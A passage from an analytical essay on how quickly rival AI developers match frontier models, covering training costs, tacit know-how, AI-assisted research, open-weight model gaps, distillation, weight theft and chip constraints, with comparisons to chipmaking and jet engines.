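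Evaluation also depends on judgement. Public tests are easy to run, but a model may have been trained on the answers, so companies also write private tests. Both kinds of test can miss faults. The engineers building SmolLM3 noticed one by talking to the model. Their software had deleted all the system messages, which tell a model how to behave, from the training data.

### How much a trial costs

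How fast a follower can learn depends largely on how much each trial costs and how long it takes. The table uses DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Trial | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small training trial for SmolLM3 | 1½ days | About $600 |
| Final run of SmolLM3 | 30 days | About $550,000 |
| Final training of DeepSeek-V3 | About 2 months | $5.6 million |
| Set of single-crystal turbine blades, with prototypes | 60 to 90 weeks | Over $600,000 |
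| Correcting an advanced chip design after manufacture | 6 to 12 months | $50 million to $100 million |

Thirty rounds of trial and error, run one after another, could take about six weeks with small training trials, compared with seven and a half years if each round required processing a wafer. A training team can also run many trials at once if it has enough chips. Training has no equivalent of waiting for an engine to reach 20,000 hours in service, though some faults in a model appear only after millions of people have used it.

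The final runs are only part of the expense. SmolLM3's trials, debugging and restart took 161,280 chip-hours, 58 per cent as many as the final run. DeepSeek's $5.6 million excludes its earlier research and trials. Frontier models cost far more than anything in the table. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry was getting to models that cost between $100 million and $10 billion to train. At those prices a company can't afford many failed runs, so experience of full-size runs is scarce, as it is for the largest engines.

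Hugging Face calls training "a learning-by-doing discipline", and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. Chip factories need customers' orders to get practice, but an AI developer can get more practice by buying more chips, if it can get them. A chip shortage would therefore slow a follower in two ways, by limiting the size of its models and the number of experiments it can run.

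### A few lines of code, or a craft?

People who work on or study AI disagree about how much of the leaders' advantage is tacit. Amodei has stressed secrecy. In the same talk, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that many of the industry's algorithmic secrets were "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". The repair to SmolLM3 makes this believable, since a few lines determined whether a month of computing would be worth the money. Such a secret is codified knowledge, so a spy or a former employee can pass it on in an email, even though finding it may have taken a company thousands of trials.

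Amodei was asking the US government to help protect companies from industrial espionage, so he had reason to emphasise how easily their secrets could leak. He also gave no example. A stolen line of code might be worth much less to a company with different data and software, just as the recommended share of computer code didn't suit SmolLM3. And he described the models as something "we grow" more than build, which sounds more like a craft.

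Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view. Their National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper, *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, describes frontier AI knowledge as "highly tacit and fast-moving". They traced about 22,000 people in the United States who had trained under some 2,000 of the most-cited AI scientists. Companies that hired these people became 8 to 13 per cent more productive, and the effect grew with time.

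This is weak evidence about frontier training. The researchers assert in their introduction that the knowledge is tacit, citing a 2015 article that predates modern large language models. They measured the productivity of companies across the economy, few of which train frontier models. The graduates may also have brought published knowledge that nobody else in the company had read. They went to many industries rather than mainly to the largest technology companies, so if they did carry tacit know-how, they were spreading it widely.

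Lewis Tunstall, who worked on SmolLM3, takes a position between these two. In the lecture summary *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, he says that most of the decisions that mattered "never make it into the final paper". Published reports are tidy because they leave out the failed ideas and the late-night debugging. But Tunstall and his colleagues then wrote much of this down. In Collins's terms, it was relational tacit knowledge, which people can explain if they take the trouble.

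The open recipes support this middle view best. Training runs do take skill at diagnosing problems, and the largest probably still need know-how that nobody has published. But a small team seems able to supply that skill. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough chips could now pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3, which came out in 2024. A frontier team would have to be larger, because the estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and the model was already a year old when the estimate was made. Still, a rival can hire such a team much more easily than it can recreate the thousands of suppliers behind an EUV machine.

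Some useful know-how also develops outside the leading companies. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025) points out that users were prompting models to reason step by step before OpenAI trained its o1 model to do so by itself. It calls smaller companies that build products around models "incubators of tacit knowledge".

### When AI does the research

AI models have begun to do this work. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

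IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic started from a list of about 15,000 tasks drawn from its internal records for July, including chat messages. Claude investigated how people and AI had shared the work, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated each task was. The speed of the change is more informative than the exact figure because Claude was grading its own contribution. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also says the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, which would make later figures easier to trust.

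Knowing which tasks are worth doing is a separate skill from leading them. Anthropic tested it by showing Claude real research sessions and asking it to choose the next step. Claude's choice beat the researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*. But in these sessions the researcher had gone on to take a wrong turn, so their choices were easier to beat than usual. Choosing which problems matter most is probably the most tacit part of the work, and Anthropic said that Claude had not yet shown the taste to do it.

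OpenAI's results may show what faster research can do. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining losses of 13 of its models, measured on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Help from AI is one possible cause of the acceleration.

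In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and got the benefit of two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, OpenAI resembled Intel, an experienced leader that got stuck at 10 nm. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page begun in 2024, nostalgebraist says that the pace of improvement in general ability roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025, which could mean that each company sped up when it learned to do reinforcement learning on a large scale. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's change.

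The loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. It does not depend on reinforcement learning at all (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that broader measures of capability don't show the sharp break that OpenAI's losses do. There is less than a year of data since the change, so nobody can yet say how much of it came from AI.

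AI could weaken tacit know-how as a barrier by putting it into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics tutoring. The researchers gave GPT-4o conversations that contained both novice and expert replies to children's mistakes, and asked it to work out the steps the experts followed. Other novices who wrote replies with the help of these steps came closer to the experts' scores than those whose guidance was based on interviews with expert tutors. GPT-4o also scored the replies, though the researchers checked a sample of its scores against human tutors' ratings.

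Tutoring children is very different from training a frontier model, but the experts' behaviour was already in writing, and so is most of what an AI developer does, in code, chat messages and the logs of past runs. A model can learn from these records, but it can't learn from text how a warped cooling hose feels to an ASML engineer.

Whether this helps followers or leaders depends on who has the better models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found rapid progress in models that anyone can use, so a newcomer can already get expert help with a failed run. But the leading companies can use their newest models before releasing them, and can choose to keep them private.

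In the simple model of a leader and a follower, AI could either lengthen or shorten the follower's lag. Using invented figures, a follower that works at half the leader's speed, while leaks close a tenth of the gap each month, is five months behind. If AI doubles both speeds, the lag remains five months, although the difference in capability doubles. If the leader's private model doubles its speed while public models raise the follower's by only 50 per cent, the lag grows to just over six months. But if public models also help the follower work out what the leader did, so that leaks close 15 per cent of the gap each month, the lag shrinks to about four months. On these assumptions, the increase in leakage outweighs the leader's larger gain in research speed.

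Even a little published information can help competitors. OpenAI has published its models' losses, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The figures don't reveal how OpenAI improved, but rivals can learn from them that a large improvement is possible, and a rival with capable AI models can search faster for a way to achieve it.

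A model that can do research is also a new way to store know-how. Its developer can sell access to it, as ASML sells its machines, or keep it in-house, as Rolls-Royce keeps its wax-assembly machine. Unlike either machine, the model is a file, so anyone who steals it and has enough chips to run it gets its ability to do new research as well as the know-how it already holds.

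## How quickly frontier AI has been matched, and by what routes

The best-studied case of developers catching up with a frontier model is GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier counted nine similar models that other developers built over the next two years. DeepMind had trained a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months later. The first equally good model released to outsiders was Meta's OPT-175B, in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3.

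Both figures depend on what counts as a match. DeepMind did not announce Gopher for another year, so outsiders at the time would have put the lag at 19 months. OPT-175B was about 2 per cent less accurate than GPT-3 across 14 tests, but Cottier treated the two as equal. Meta gave the weights only to researchers it had approved. OpenAI had also moved beyond GPT-3, and finished training GPT-4 about three months after OPT-175B came out.

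Cottier consulted about 30 specialists and concluded that the main obstacle was computing power, followed by expertise. He estimated that OpenAI spent $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including trials, with a core team of 25 people. Meta spent about $6 million and needed 11 people, largely because chips had improved and other developers had published their training software. These figures are rough, and the true cost of GPT-3 could be anywhere from a third of his estimate to nearly three times his estimate.

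Money could partly replace expertise. Cottier estimated that a developer with $10 million for computing could have replicated GPT-3 using about four people with two years' combined experience of such work, because it could afford failed runs. With $2 million, the developer would have needed skills and hardware that only three to seven laboratories had.

Google and DeepMind already had the chips and the engineers. According to Cottier at Rethink Priorities, they had not realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably models improved with size, until OpenAI showed them. He guessed that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have taken about six months longer to discover either.

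### How far behind followers are now

By the end of 2026 the gaps were much shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models, which companies sell access to without releasing the weights. For each open model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index of general ability. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

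The gap grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The gap would be 52 days if counted from 23 October, when the model went on sale.

On Epoch AI's own index, the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months before. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the underlying scores: 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, and 162 for GPT-5.5, released in April. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

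Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cybersecurity tests. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In December 2026, its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

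| What the test measured | Follower | Model or level it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| General ability, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |
| Cybersecurity index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
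| Long simulated attacks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
| New simulated attacks, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months |

SMIC, by comparison, was about four years behind TSMC even when it could buy most of its tools. If the follower's own research runs at half the leader's speed, the simple leader-follower model implies that about 17 per cent of the gap leaks away each month when the lag is three months, but only 1 per cent when it is four years.

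### What these gaps leave out

All of these comparisons use models that the public, or at least outside testers, can try, but the leaders have better ones that they have not released. Rethink Priorities estimates that developers delayed publication of GPT-3 by four months and Gopher by nine. Delays that long today would mean that an apparent three-month gap was really seven to twelve months. Followers also have unreleased models, but a company trying to prove that it has caught up has less reason to wait.

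The choice of test matters at least as much. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 matched the frontier as it stood 71 days earlier, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis used a different set of tests and found that open models didn't match GPT-4o until DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o. Kimi K3.1 Pro looked even better on another index from the company whose scores Raschka used. On the day the model went on sale, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

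Developers can also tune a model to the tests, deliberately or by training it on similar problems. In the first half of 2026, open models were roughly four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions were private. Some of this difference may arise because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work slightly worse.

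Ordinary work is harder to score. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks taken from its own work, with about as much background as a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart report that the closed models did best on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, while the open ones struggled even with those. AISI may have found the same weakness, since GLM-5.2 was further behind on a simulated attack that would take an expert 20 hours than on short exercises. But AISI had fewer long tests than short ones, and could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or lost track of the task.

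### Companies that caught up quickly

Several companies have reached or approached the frontier within two or three years. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and released Claude in March 2023, on the same day as GPT-4. The founders had worked on GPT-3, so Anthropic started with much of OpenAI's know-how.

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with researchers from OpenAI, Google and DeepMind. Its Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as OpenAI's o3, which scored 147.3. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI used over seven times as much computing to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which scored slightly higher a month later. If so, xAI may have used more chips to make up for some of its inexperience, as Cottier's $10 million developer could have done.

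DeepSeek, also founded in 2023, had far fewer chips. Raschka puts its R1 model 130 days behind the frontier at its release in January 2025. DeepSeek hired few people from the leading laboratories, and more than half of the researchers on its papers had never studied or worked outside China. Its owner, though, was a hedge fund that had run large AI computing clusters for years. Even so, nothing comparable has happened in jet engines, where no newcomer has built a competitive large turbofan from published papers and local graduates.

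### Meta, Amazon and the cost of hiring

Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed users in April 2025, even though Meta had as much money as any rival, huge numbers of chips and years of practice. Meta had submitted a specially tuned version to a popular ranking site, and the version people could download did much worse there. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". Meta never released Behemoth, the largest model in the series.

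Lost know-how may have contributed to Llama 4's problems. By that spring, 11 of the 14 researchers named on Meta's first Llama paper had left the company, several of them for the French start-up Mistral. But hundreds of people had worked on the successful Llama 3, and most of those 14 had left before Llama 4. Outside analysts blamed weak data, a new way of handling long texts and a change to the design partway through training. Intel had similar trouble with its 10 nm process, when it tried too many new things at once.

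Meta responded by paying for experienced people. In June 2025 it agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such prices can make sense. If a training run costs $1 billion and an experienced researcher lowers the chance of failure by ten percentage points, the researcher saves $100 million on average on that run alone. Companies may also pay that much for talent in general, or to keep people away from rivals.

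In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index when the best public model scored 157.7. At the pace of that period, the gap was about six weeks of progress. Meta had returned to near the frontier within ten months of its hiring campaign. It had also bought more chips and reorganised its research, so hiring doesn't explain all of its recovery. Still, Meta moved much faster than SMIC, which needed years to progress even after hiring Liang Mong-song and a large team.

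Amazon's experience shows that money and chips are not enough to match frontier AI. It is one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, but its Ergo model was about three months further behind the frontier than the best model from Moonshot, a much smaller company. Amazon may have cared less about catching up, though, since it is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude.

Engineers can change jobs more easily in AI than in chipmaking. California, where most of the leading American labs are based, does not enforce noncompete agreements. In chipmaking, a Taiwanese court barred Liang from working at Samsung until 2016. People also move to China. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, in early 2025 to lead research on its models, and Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI later that year.

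### Papers, open weights and theft

Cottier expected the leading developers to publish less about their models, and they have. But followers still publish a great deal, which helps them keep up with one another. Moonshot, for example, built on DeepSeek's published design. Cottier called this a "diffusion cascade", in which one developer's data, software or small models make it easier for the next to build a large model.

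Releasing open weights shares more than publishing a paper because it gives away the finished model. Anyone with enough chips can run Kimi K3.1 Pro or train it for a new purpose without repeating Moonshot's work. They can also study it and use it as a starting point, though they won't learn how to build its successor from the weights alone. The closest equivalent in jet engines would be a free engine that could be copied instantly.

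A thief could get the same benefits from closed weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill a terabyte, which a fast office internet connection could transfer in a little over two hours. In the best-known leak so far, somebody posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing them with researchers.

Spies can also steal the know-how behind a model. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while he was involved with Chinese start-ups. Most of what he took was written knowledge about running very large computations, which a follower can't learn by questioning a chatbot.

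### What a rival can learn from a model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It works because a language model's answers are examples of the behaviour a rival wants, and a model can learn that behaviour by training on them. A rival can measure the shape of a finished turbine blade, but no machine can learn how to cast blades from ten thousand finished ones. An engine maker can also keep its furnace settings secret when it sells blades, whereas an AI company has to show customers the answers it sells.

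Some outputs are more useful for distillation than others. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google explained in 2015 that a student model can also learn from the probabilities another model gives to its less likely answers. A model that recognises a photograph of a BMW might give a small probability to a rubbish lorry and a far smaller one to a carrot, from which the student can learn that cars look more like lorries than like carrots. Leading companies now reveal few of these probabilities. Many also hide the full reasoning that their models write before answering, partly to make distillation harder.

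DeepSeek measured how much smaller models gain from training on a larger model's answers. It trained smaller open models on about 800,000 worked answers, most of them from its R1 model. One with 32 billion weights then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a hard mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning, without R1's answers.

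In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, of which MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil OpenAI's models.

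If each exchange came to 2,000 tokens, Moonshot's alleged exchanges with Claude would total less than 0.05 per cent of the text used to pretrain Kimi K2. But DeepSeek's experiment suggests that a few hundred thousand good answers can greatly improve a pretrained model. Moonshot's alleged collection was about four times the size of DeepSeek's set of worked answers, while the collection DeepSeek allegedly took from Claude was less than a fifth the size of that set. On these figures, distillation from Claude could have helped Moonshot a good deal but probably helped DeepSeek little. Anthropic could count the exchanges but could not see how the companies used them.

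In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China replied that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) saw no evidence for the charge and pointed to K3's technical innovations.

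The dates limit how much Fable 5 can have contributed to K3. Raschka's figures imply that Fable 5 came out around 9 June, about 38 days before Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July. That is long enough to collect answers and use them in the last stages of training, but not to pretrain a large model. Moonshot could also have used earlier versions of Claude.

K3's poor results in cybersecurity gave the charge some indirect support. When British and American government testers asked models to exploit 41 flaws in Chrome, the leading American models scored 76.2 per cent on average and K3 scored 32.2 per cent, although its general scores were strong. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 had learned from Claude's answers, and that Anthropic's filters had kept advanced hacking out of those answers. Moonshot may instead have put little effort into training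 K3 to hack, which would also explain the scores. By December AISI had found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about as good as Claude Mythos 5 at simulated attacks, so Moonshot either got round the filters or taught its model these skills in another way.

### Whether a follower can pass its teacher

A student that only imitates can at best become equal to its teacher. In the usual form of distillation, the student's loss is

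loss = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

where p(x) is the probability the teacher gives to an output x, and q(x) is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the training copies the teacher's mistakes along with its skills.

A follower can do better by choosing which answers to copy. Suppose the teacher solves a kind of problem in 40 per cent of its attempts. If the follower asks for eight attempts at each problem, about 98 per cent of the problems will have at least one right answer (1 − 0.6^8). A student that learned to give those answers the first time would beat its teacher on such problems. This works for mathematics and code, where a program can pick out the right answers, but less well for judgement or taste. The follower could also combine several teachers, or continue with its own reinforcement learning. DeepMind's AlphaGo began by imitating strong human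 Go players, then improved by playing against itself and beat one of the world's best players in 2016.

Passing the leader for good is harder than catching up. In the model of a leader and a follower, the leak is a share of the gap between them, so it shrinks to nothing as the follower draws level. After that, the follower can get ahead only if its own research is faster than the leader's. The follower also has to wait for each new AI model before it can learn from it, and the leader can lengthen that wait by keeping its best model private.

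Leaders also learn from user feedback, which a model's outputs don't contain. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will pull ahead by training directly on this feedback, much as engine makers learn from worn parts. That would favour the company with the most demanding customers. An earlier Interconnects piece describes open models as being in "a state of perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible.

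The Chinese government evidently thinks its developers have know-how worth protecting. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licences for open-source exports, so it would do little to stop the spread of open weights, but it could make unpublished Chinese methods harder for foreign companies to buy.

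### How chips hold followers back

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The amount added each quarter, they report, has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If both countries' totals grow at that rate, China, with about a seventh as much computing power, is a little over two years behind. Its best models are only months behind, so Chinese developers must be getting much more out of each chip, learning a great deal from the leaders, or both.

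Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4 had six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 was trained with about one-hundredth as much computing, though the figure for Grok 4 is speculative and xAI may have used its chips wastefully. By the same estimates, Kimi K2.5 used about one-eleventh as much computing as GPT-5, which scored a little higher.

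The shortage is more obvious when a model becomes popular. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. In the terms used for chips and engines, Moonshot had demonstrated a model nearly equal to the leader's but could not yet produce it on the leader's scale. Krywko points out that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own chips, so openness is partly a way round the shortage.

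Smuggling is another way Chinese companies get chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data that suggest $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that a White House official said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips for K3, though Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. The legal alternative at home is mostly Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei depends on SMIC's scarce 7 nm capacity. Defects in SMIC's wafers and its inability to buy EUV machines therefore hold back Chinese AI developers, even when they know exactly how to train a model.

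How much this lengthens their lag depends on whether they can use what leaks to them. In the three-month example, losing all their own research would only double the lag to six months, as long as leaks still closed 17 per cent of the gap each month. But a follower needs chips to turn a paper or a set of answers into a working model. If the leaders' next advance depends on a training run that no Chinese company has the chips to repeat, Chinese developers will have to wait for more chips or find a method that needs less computing power, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5.
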